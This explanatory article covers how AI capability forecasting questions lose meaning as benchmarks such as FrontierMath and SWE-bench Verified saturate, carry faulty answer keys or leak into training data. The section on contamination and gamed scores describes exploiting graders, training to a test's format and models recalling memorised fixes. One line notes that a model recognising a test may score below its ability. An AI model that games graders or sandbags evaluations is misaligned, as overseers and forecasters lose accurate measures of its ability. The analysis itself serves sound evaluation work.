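# Keeping AI capability questions meaningful as benchmarks saturate and definitions shift

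## What an AI capability question asks and how it is settled

A capability question is a forecasting question about what AI systems will be able to do, or when. Forecasters answer with a probability ("40% by the end of 2028") or with probabilities spread over dates, and a written rule later determines how close they came. Such questions appear on forecasting websites, in betting markets and in surveys of experts, and people use the answers to judge how fast AI is advancing. Many stay open for years, usually under their original rules, and in that time a rule can stop measuring the ability that made the question worth asking.

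### The parts of a question

An invented example of an AI capability question is "Will an AI system score at least 90% on the Contract Review Exam before January 1, 2029?" That sentence is the headline. Below it are background for readers who don't know the exam and then the *resolution criteria*, the written rules for which events settle the question and how. For this question, the criteria would have to cover which edition of the exam counts, whether the system may search the web, how many attempts it gets and who must publish the score. Turning a vague idea ("AI can do a junior lawyer's work") into such rules is called *operationalization*.

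A question's criteria determine how it is settled, while its headline serves to attract readers. On Metaculus, a website that pools the probabilities of thousands of forecasters, the criteria also override the background wherever the two conflict. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, question writers also give a closing date, after which nobody can change a forecast, and a resolution date, when they expect the outcome to be known, though this is often only a guess.

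A *resolver* (a person, a panel or a process) then enters the outcome, and forecasters get a score. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, with YES counting as 1 and NO as 0. Lower is better. If the question ends in YES, a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The combined forecast of the Metaculus community scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. Under a rule like this, forecasters do best by giving their honest probability that the resolver will enter YES, which may differ from their probability that AI can review contracts.

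### Who writes questions and who settles them

On Metaculus, any user can propose a question, moderators edit it, and only the site's administrators can resolve it. On Manifold, which uses a play currency, anyone can open a market, and its creator settles it. Creators have so much discretion that "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?" is an acceptable question. Moderators overturn a creator's decision only in exceptional cases.

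Real-money markets give a question's author less discretion. On Polymarket, a winning share pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing. Polymarket warns traders that a market's title describes the question while its rules define the outcome. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone may challenge it within two hours. If traders challenge two proposals in a row, holders of the crypto token UMA vote on the outcome. Kalshi, another real-money exchange, decides outcomes itself, using each contract's terms and data from a source the contract names, as its *Market Outcomes* explains.

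In an expert survey, the researchers write the questions and choose who answers them. One example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, it has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, and 60 "superforecasters", people who made very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. A survey can also ask about beliefs that nobody will ever score for accuracy.

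### What a benchmark measures

Many capability questions take their criteria from a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match the key exactly.

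Whether the task and metric represent the phenomenon is a question of *construct validity*, a term from psychological testing for the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Small features of a test can also matter a lot. For example, the writers of a calculator-free exam such as the AIME, an American mathematics competition, pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers.

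*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis, observes that researchers tend to report benchmark results as though they were general capabilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points to the language researchers have borrowed from the testing of people. When someone describes a person as good at reasoning, listeners have a fair idea of what else that person can probably do, but the same description of a language model is much less informative because the model's strengths may not cluster as a person's do.

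### Letter, purpose and latent capability

A capability question built on a benchmark therefore involves three things that may not match. The *letter* is what the resolution criteria literally require, here a score of 90% on the Contract Review Exam, by the date and from an accepted source. The *purpose* is what the writer hoped to find out, perhaps whether law firms could hand routine contract work to software. The *latent capability* is the ability to review contracts. Nobody observes this ability directly, and the exam score is only a *proxy*, an observable stand-in for it.

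A question can resolve YES even though the system lacks the capability, for instance because the exam's answers were in the training data. It can also fail to resolve YES after a system has gained the capability, perhaps because nobody pays to run the exam on the best system, or because the answer key has so many errors that a perfect lawyer would score 88%. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can fail to capture the uncertainty its writer cared about.

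The clearest early case of a question settling as NO even though the event happened comes from outside AI. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a missile had left North Korean airspace. The department told the exchange that it would make no such statement, and the contract settled as NO. Gil does not think the rule was obviously bad, since the department normally reports launches.

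If forecasters see such a gap coming, Gil argues, they forecast the technicality, and the person who asked learns little about missiles. If they don't, they forecast the real event and lose points or money, but the person who asked still gets useful probabilities. That seems to have happened with the missile contract. A bad resolution spoils the earlier forecasts as a record of who forecasts well, but they may still have been useful to the person who asked.

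One defence is to tell the resolver to follow the truth over the named source. Unless the question writer states otherwise, Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer and treats the source as a means of finding it. This rule would probably have helped with the missile contract, but it helps less with a benchmark question, because the true answer to "what did the system score?" is still a score.

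### How much a YES is worth

Some gap between letter and latent capability is unavoidable, so the useful thing to know is how much an answer still tells. Let C stand for the capability, and suppose that a reader starts out 30% confident that C will exist by the deadline. What a YES does to that belief depends on two further numbers: the chance of a YES if the capability exists, and the chance of a YES if it doesn't. Bayes' rule combines them:

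P(C given YES) = P(YES given C) × P(C) / [P(YES given C) × P(C) + P(YES given not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose the exam is new and its problems are secret. A capable system would pass with probability 0.9, and if no system had the capability, one might still pass with probability 0.1. After a YES, the reader's belief rises from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

If the problems leak, capable systems pass a little more often (0.95), but systems without the capability can pass by recalling answers, and their chance of passing rises to 0.6. The probability that a system has the capability, given the same YES, is then 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.42), or about 40%. The question has lost most of its value as evidence, even though its wording hasn't changed.

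A question is more informative the further P(YES given C) exceeds P(YES given not C). If the two are equal, either answer leaves the reader's probability of C at 30%. A question can also fail in the opposite way, by resolving NO when the capability is real. Suppose the criteria are so strict, or the exam so rarely run, that the question resolves YES only 40% of the time with the capability and 5% of the time without it.

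| Invented exam | P(YES given C) | P(YES given not C) | Belief after YES | Belief after NO | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and secret | 0.90 | 0.10 | 79% | 5% | 34 points |
| Leaked | 0.95 | 0.60 | 40% | 5% | 15 points |
| Too strict | 0.40 | 0.05 | 77% | 21% | 15 points |

The average shift is how far the reader's estimate moves from 30% on average, with each answer weighted by its probability. It equals 2 × P(C) × P(not C) × the difference between the two likelihoods, so it is the same for the leaked exam and the over-strict one, which both have a difference of 0.35. After the leak, a YES is weaker evidence of the capability, but a NO is still strong evidence that the capability is missing. A NO on the over-strict exam is only weak evidence of that.

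These likelihoods are judgements. P(YES given C) includes the chance that someone runs the test, publishes the result and satisfies the resolver. P(YES given not C) includes the chance of a YES through leaks, tricks or generous readings of the rules. Both likelihoods also change while the question is open.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measured how informative AI questions are by having eight skilled forecasters estimate how likely various AI events were and how far each would shift their belief that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. An event that would change minds but almost certainly won't happen scores low on this measure. The team compared questions drawn from interviews, mostly with AI experts, with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones, and among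 questions resolving by 2030 the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. This is weak evidence, because it comes from eight people making quick guesses about remote risks. The study also measured informativeness only about extinction, so a popular question about machine intelligence could score badly and still tell readers a lot about machine intelligence. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how much its answer would change anyone's mind about something larger.

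### Ambiguous and annulled questions

Some questions close with neither a YES nor a NO. Metaculus resolves a question as *ambiguous* when reality is unclear, because reports conflict or the information never appears. It *annuls* a question when reality is clear but the question has failed. If a company reported 91% on the Contract Review Exam, an outside tester reported 84%, and nobody could establish which figure was right, the question would be ambiguous. If the exam's owners replaced half the problems in 2027 and the criteria did not say which edition counts, Metaculus could annul the question even if everyone knew each system's score on each edition.

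Metaculus lists several reasons for annulling a question. The criteria may not cover what happened, or events may overturn an unstated assumption, such as that a data source will keep its method. A question may also have no clear way to resolve NO, which leaves YES and annulment as the only realistic outcomes. Annulment became a separate outcome in April 2023; before then, Metaculus resolved all such questions as "ambiguous". Forecasters receive no score on annulled or ambiguous questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the site's historical annulment rate at roughly 8%.

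Metaculus argues that it is fair to discard an ambiguous question even when everybody can see what its author meant. It compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read them carefully and reach different reasonable interpretations, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own. Discarding questions can seem wasteful, and Gil notes that forecasters have less reason to work on a question that may earn them nothing.

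### Easy to check or worth asking

The simplest way to avoid such endings is to ask only about things that are easy to verify. Metaculus recommends asking whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria had been met, a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Even a clairvoyant would find "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" hard to answer definitively, since nobody has settled how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. That limit is tight, since an expert who carefully resolved ordinary news questions for Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes on each, even with AI assistance. A question that required lawyers to read an AI system's contract reviews would have to be important enough to justify an exception.

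Benchmark scores pass these filters easily, which largely explains why capability questions rely on them. The things people most want to know often fail them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a trade-off between rigor and relevance, since some questions can be resolved rigorously but are of doubtful relevance, while others are "indisputably relevant albeit of shaky resolvability".

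Defining terms precisely also takes work, and it does not always produce agreement. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, reports that a colleague knew of at least five operationalizations of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Even "leading lab" took his group some work to define. They settled on any lab that, within the past two years, had done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. Applying that definition requires records of the largest training runs, which may not exist when the question comes due.

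Gil points out that some vagueness helps when nobody can write criteria that are both clear and faithful to a question's purpose, because it lets a trusted resolver follow that purpose. But forecasters then have to predict how the resolver will decide, which is harder and usually less interesting. In the discussion under *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one commenter grants that the average Manifold market is far too vague, but adds that on Metaculus it is not uncommon for a technicality to produce a resolution that differs from the answer most people would give.

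LEAP's researchers wanted to know how likely slow, moderate or rapid AI progress was by 2030, but they gave up some directness to get a question they could score. They asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The initial report wrongly presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. A panelist who is 80% sure of rapid progress, and who expects the panel to agree about whatever happens, could sensibly answer that nearly everyone will pick "rapid". In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that many respondents had probably misread the question too. The LEAP team corrected the report's wording and maintained that its main findings stood. titotal proposed asking for the probability of each scenario outright, even though nobody could score the answer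 cleanly, and adding separate scoreable questions.

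## Saturated benchmarks

Benchmark scores are easy to check, but they stop tracking improvements in ability once they can't rise any further. A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading systems score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. This is especially a problem for forecasting questions, because their writers choose the benchmark and threshold years ahead, when nobody knows how close to the maximum scores will be.

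### Why scores stop informing near the ceiling

Suppose the invented Contract Review Exam has 100 items. When the best systems score around 50%, they can still improve on about 50 items, but at 95% only five are left. Those five are also an unrepresentative sample of contract work, since they are the ones strong systems keep getting wrong.

Some of the items that systems still miss on a saturated benchmark are hard, and others have a wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong on 12 of 100 items, a flawless system scores 88%. A system that scores 84% seems to fail about one item in six, but 12 of its 16 misses come from errors in the key, and it fails only four of the 88 correctly keyed items.

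Chance also affects scores. The items are a sample of those the exam's writers could have chosen, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a score s on n items, the standard error (the typical size of this variation) is about √(s(1 − s)/n). Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, lists scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. It gives GPT-5.5 Pro 87.7% and Claude Fable 5 87.0%, with margins of 1.9 and 2.0 points, about what the formula gives. The standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 2.0²), or 2.8 points. The gap between the two models is 0.7 points, and it would have to reach about 5.4 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models problem by problem would reduce the noise somewhat, but probably not enough to rank them.

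*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the score gap between a benchmark's best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap. A small result indicates saturation. By this measure, 29 of 60 text benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, including 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old.

The count of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how the team measured saturation. To stop huge tests from dominating, the team used the square root of the number of items, which treats a 10,000-item test as if it had 100. With the full number, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. The measure also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so a benchmark can count as saturated when five models all score around 20%. Akhtar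 and colleagues call this stagnation, and better models may end it.

### Equal gains in ability, unequal gains in score

A common model of test results places systems and items on one scale and makes the chance of a correct answer a logistic function of the distance between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In the table, every sound item on the exam has difficulty 0, and each row adds one unit of ability.

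| Ability | Score, sound key | Gain over previous row | Score, 12 faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | – | 1.6% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 | 4.2% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 10.5% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 23.7% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 44.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 64.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 83.8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 86.4% |

Even when ability rises steadily, someone who reads points as ability sees a slow start, a sudden leap and then a plateau. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) blames the lower half of this curve for some of his own errors. He says he was slow to see that doubling a low score, say from 2% to 4%, takes as much progress as doubling 10% to 20%, and much more than adding two points to 10%. This is roughly true on the logistic curve, where those rises take 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2 units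 of ability. The upper half mirrors the lower, so going from 96% to 98% takes the same gain in ability as going from 2% to 4%.

Noise also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the gains do. On a 100-item benchmark, a system half a unit better than a rival scoring 50% leads by 12 points, or 1.8 standard errors. Against a rival scoring 95%, the same advantage gives a lead of less than 2 points, or 0.7 standard errors.

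If a question depends on whether a system scores at least 85% on the exam with 12 faulty items, the system must get 97% of the sound items right, which takes an ability of 3.3. With a sound key, 1.7 would have been enough. If the threshold is 90%, no amount of ability is enough, and the question resolves NO even if every law firm has handed its routine contract work to software. A YES would most likely mean that the system had learned the key, including its mistakes.

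### How fast the forecast benchmarks filled up

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, how well AI would do on FrontierMath. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of experts expected at least 90%, the level the paper calls saturation. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts across the survey's questions, but expected slightly less progress.

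Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most, forecasting 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was about 40% at the end of 2025, so it had passed his 2026 forecast a year early. By September 2026 it was 94%, and had passed the median expert's 2030 forecast more than four years early. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so not all of the rise reflects greater ability.

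Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, passed the forecasts even sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert, surveyed in late 2025, forecast scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the benchmark's hard problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel's forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected 60% or more by 2030.

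This second case is weaker evidence of fast progress than it looks. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the hard subset had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier leaders had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Each problem changes the score by almost 7 percentage points, and a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. Todd's 53% would correspond to eight of the 15 problems.

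Some forecasters did anticipate the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through the AI Digest newsletter and its outreach on X. When the survey opened, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's new o3 model. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The respondents expected rapid progress and were forecasting only a year ahead. Their accuracy suggests that LEAP's forecasts were low partly because of who was asked and how far ahead they had to look.

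### What happens to the questions

When scores on a benchmark rise quickly, a question about whether they will reach a threshold can resolve years early and then provide no information about later progress. For example, a question asked in 2025 about whether AI would reach 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 would have resolved by September 2026, more than four years early.

Questions with numerical ranges can stop being informative before they resolve. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* offered five ranges, the highest running from 30% to 100%. Once traders had put an 89% probability on that range, the market gave little indication of whether the best score would be near 30% or far above it. Manifold sent traders to a duplicate market with more suitable ranges.

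A faulty answer key can have the opposite effect and keep a question from ever resolving YES. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* (2024) ruled in December 2024 that only the original benchmark counts. Epoch AI later corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in the benchmark's main section, Tiers 1–3, and removed five. If a correct solver would have lost the point on every one of those problems, the highest possible score was 57%. Some of the faults may have been harmless, but about two-thirds would have had to be for a score of 85% to be possible. That is unlikely, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid. A trader had asked whether the original benchmark would include small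 corrections, and the creator's reply left that open. The question probably could not have resolved YES on the uncorrected problems, although AI had passed 85% on the corrected ones by the summer of 2026.

Forecasters who suspect such a ceiling start to predict the ceiling instead of the ability. On the Manifold market, one commenter reasoned that a reported error rate of 10% made 85% "pretty hard" to reach and proposed a new market on 85% of the *solvable* problems. Another put the error rate at 5% and calculated that a system would need to solve about 90% of the sound problems to reach 85% overall. On Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved NO, the reasons given for a lower forecast also included "Error rate is probably 10%". Forecasts for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified likewise clustered near its supposed ceiling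 of about 90%.

This is sensible forecasting, but it makes the probabilities hard to use. In early 2026 the Manifold price was 35%. A trader would arrive at 35% if they were 70% sure that AI would have the ability and saw a 50% chance that the key would allow the score. A trader who trusted the key completely but was only 35% sure of the ability would arrive at the same figure. Readers therefore can't tell from the price alone how likely traders think AI is to have the mathematical ability.

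The traders' ceilings were also wrong. One automated account kept betting on NO because, it said, Epoch AI's analysis implied that current architectures would stall at around 70%. That analysis was apparently *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), which estimated only how many problems the models of October 2025 could solve between them if run repeatedly. It did not extend that estimate to later models, and it repeated a projection that a single model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. It used a cautious figure of 10% for the share of faulty problems, less than a quarter of what the 2026 review found.

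Some people in the AI Digest survey forecast scores above the theoretical maximum on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks where 1 is the level of a human expert. Epoch AI calculated that maximum to be 1.82.

### When early saturation is the finding

Saturation is not necessarily a failure. If a test that most experts expected to last beyond 2030 saturated in 2026, that surprise may be the most useful information the question could have produced. Akhtar and colleagues write that on a valid, well-designed benchmark, scores that converge near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task.

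The objection holds when the items are sound, the rise reflects ability, and the person asking wanted to know how soon AI would reach a given level. It mostly holds for FrontierMath, and the best evidence comes from outside the benchmark. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. It also seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems set in 2000), though formal validation could take several years. None of these problems had an answer key that could leak or need correcting. Todd had given a Millennium solution a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Anyone who took the early saturation of FrontierMath as a sign that research mathematics was next would have made a better forecast.

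Even then, a saturated benchmark gives only a lower bound on ability. On the invented exam, systems with abilities of 4 and 6 score 98.2% and 99.8%, but they differ in ability as much as systems that score 27% and 73%. If the question was how far AI would get by 2030, an early YES leaves most of it unanswered.

It can also be unclear what kind of progress saturated a benchmark. In October 2025 the best single run on FrontierMath scored 29%, but Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model. It suggested tracking whether later gains came from those problems, which would mean that models had become more reliable, or from the rest, which would mean that they could do something new. Corrections to the test made this harder to judge. No model had solved the other 43%, and about 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 turned out to need correction or removal. The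 two groups may not be the same problems, but where they overlap, a "newly solved" problem may be one that models had been answering correctly all along.

### Breaks in the series

When a benchmark saturates or turns out to be faulty, its owners usually repair it or introduce a harder one, and new scores are no longer directly comparable with old ones. This has happened several times with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI tested o3 with its own methods, possibly on a different set of problems, and that in November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as many tokens (units of text). The larger allowance had already raised GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on the old problems in Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

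| Date | Best score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | under 2% | Original problems, at launch | Manifold |
| December 2024 | 24% | o3, OpenAI's own test | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | 29% | GPT-5, larger token allowance | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 41% | Before the repair | Epoch AI |
| First half of 2026 | 50% | GPT-5.4 Pro, before the repair | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | about 87% | Claude Fable 5, repaired problems | Digital Applied |
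| September 2026 | 94% | Repaired problems | Todd |

The jump from 50% to 87% reflects both better models and a corrected answer key. Testing one model on both versions would separate the two effects. Digital Applied lists such a case for GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, the hardest section, where it scored about 35% before the repair and 72.5% after. The effect is clearly large, but its size is uncertain because Tier 4 has only 43 problems and the two figures come from different reports. A question with a fixed threshold could not remain meaningful after the repair, but a question about which company leads could, because the order of the models stayed much the same.

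The rate of progress is harder to recover. Taken at face value, the rise from 40% to 94% in nine months is a gain of 3.2 units of ability on the logistic curve. But if every faulty problem had been blocking correct answers, models at the end of 2025 were already solving about 70% of the sound ones, and the gain was only 1.9 units. The same two scores are therefore compatible with rates that differ by a factor of about 1.7, which matters a great deal for judging whether progress is speeding up.

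A harder successor, such as Epoch AI's set of unsolved research problems, is more clearly a separate test, but its scores are also harder to compare with the old ones. Suppose the Contract Review Exam is replaced by a version whose items are four units more difficult. A system that scored 95% on the old exam scores 27% on the new one, and a reader couldn't tell from the two scores that its ability is unchanged. Forecasts made for the old exam also can't be scored on the new one. If a panel moves its forecasts to the new exam, it is hard to tell whether its members have changed their minds about AI or are just answering a harder question.

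Running the same systems on both tests can join the two series, but it has to be done before the old test saturates. On a 100-item exam, a score of 50% fixes a system's ability to within about 0.2 units either way, and a score of 95% only to within about 0.5. A link made after saturation carries that extra error into every later comparison. The new test therefore has to be in use while the old one still works well, which is also when the old test's owners feel the least need for a replacement. Measures that aren't scored in percentages can saturate too. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI mentions in passing that this had happened to an open-ended measure, the length of task that AI can complete as estimated by the evaluator METR.

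## Contaminated benchmarks and gamed scores

Scores on a saturated benchmark lag behind ability, but scores can also rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Benchmarks used in forecasting questions are especially prone to this, because question writers tend to pick well-known benchmarks, which are the ones AI companies most want to do well on.

### Four ways to raise a score

Take the invented Contract Review Exam again. A system's score on it could outrun its skill at contract work in four ways.

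*Contamination* occurs when a benchmark's problems or answers are in the training data. Suppose a system can solve 60% of unfamiliar items, but 40 of the 100 items have leaked and it gets 95% of those right from memory. It scores 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%. On the logistic curve, going from 60% to 74% looks like a gain of 0.64 units of ability, although the system's ability hasn't changed. This can happen without cheating, because developers train on text from the web and benchmarks end up there.

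A developer can also train for the exam's format. If every exam contract contains exactly one bad clause, a system trained on thousands of similar contracts learns to stop after finding one. If the grader gives credit for any answer that mentions "indemnity", training that rewards high scores will produce answers that mention indemnity. Finally, a developer can run the exam many times, or on many versions of the system, and publish only the best result.

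These are all cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The law has several forms, and they match the four routes fairly well:

- Picking the best of many results is *regressional*. A score is partly ability and partly luck, so whoever selects the highest score also selects for luck.
- Contamination is *causal*. Ability normally produces the score, but memorised answers produce it by another route.
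- Training for the format is *extremal*. Score and ability went together among systems that nobody had tuned for the exam, and may not among systems pushed far outside that group.
- Exploiting the grader is *adversarial*. A person or a training process in pursuit of points finds the places where points and ability come apart.

Luck, leaked answers, and training on a benchmark's format require different fixes. Averaging more runs reduces the effect of luck but not of leaked answers. New items remove the leaks, but a system trained on the old format keeps its advantage if the new items share that format.

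Scores can also err on the low side, since a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability.

### SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers and a faulty grader. Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue (a bug report or a request) that programmers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the issue and breaks nothing else. OpenAI created this version in 2024 from an older benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the older benchmark's problems, with three engineers per problem, and OpenAI kept the sound ones.

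By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, to find out whether the models or the problems were at fault. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults. In 35.5% the tests required details that the issue didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for extra features. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue doesn't give, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

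About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score was about 84%, and the leading model was already within three points of it.

The audit also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, a Django problem, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django 4.1 had introduced a parameter of that name. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the entire gain over the previous six months. Memorization could account for much of that gain, though not necessarily all of it, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

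OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. All three reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID number. GPT-5 could see the correct fixes while asking, so OpenAI had another model check that it hadn't revealed them. The results are strong evidence that the models had seen some answers, but only weak evidence of how much this helped them. OpenAI published examples without reporting how often the models reproduced such material, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score.

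The two faults made each other worse. A model can't guess an unstated name from the issue alone, but it can supply the name if it has memorized the fix. Scores near the top of the scale therefore depended increasingly on memorization. If a forecasting question had set its threshold at 85%, a YES would have reflected training data more than programming ability.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". When Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that came after the issue, because a model could otherwise look up the human fix. These steps prevent copying during the test but don't stop a model from using answers it learned in training. In an earlier review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain had already rated contamination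 risk "High" while calling the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed, so its audit was good at finding tests that are too strict but poor at finding tests that are too lenient. To look for lenient tests, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects, which account for 95 of the 500 problems, and asked whether they would accept AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes. For a question about whether AI can do a programmer's work, strict tests can therefore understate AI's ability while lenient tests overstate it, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

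Moving to a newer benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems. Automated checks followed by a researcher's judgement found that 27.4% of the problems were broken, while human engineers found that 34.1% were. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

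Most of the broken problems had faults that should block correct solutions, such as overly strict tests. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark by the automated count and 9.4% by the human one. Excluding those, the broken problems made up about a quarter of the benchmark and should have been very hard to pass honestly, which would limit an honest score to about 76%. The best model scored 80.3%. Either it guessed some unstated requirements correctly, or it had memorized them, or the audit was too harsh on some problems. A forecaster who used the rise from 23% to 80% to measure progress in programming would have to work out how much each of these contributed.

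### When a developer has the test

A company may also have access to a benchmark because it paid for it. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch AI and, according to AI Digest (2025), has the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50 questions.

A developer with access to the answers can use them to choose between versions of a model, or to decide what kinds of mathematics to train it on, without ever training on the answers themselves. OpenAI's access isn't evidence that it trained on them. The holdout set is meant to reveal any advantage from access, since a model that benefits from it should do worse on the 50 questions its developer has never seen.

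However, fifty held-out questions are too few to reveal a moderate advantage. Suppose a model scores around 50% on both 250 shared problems and 50 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.25/250 + 0.25/50), or 7.7 percentage points, so the gap would have to reach about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The holdout would reveal wholesale memorisation but could easily miss a ten-point advantage.

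A competitor's result is better evidence. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, although Anthropic did not commission the benchmark. High scores were therefore possible without OpenAI's arrangement. Access may still have helped OpenAI's earlier models, whose scores settled the questions about 2024 and 2025.

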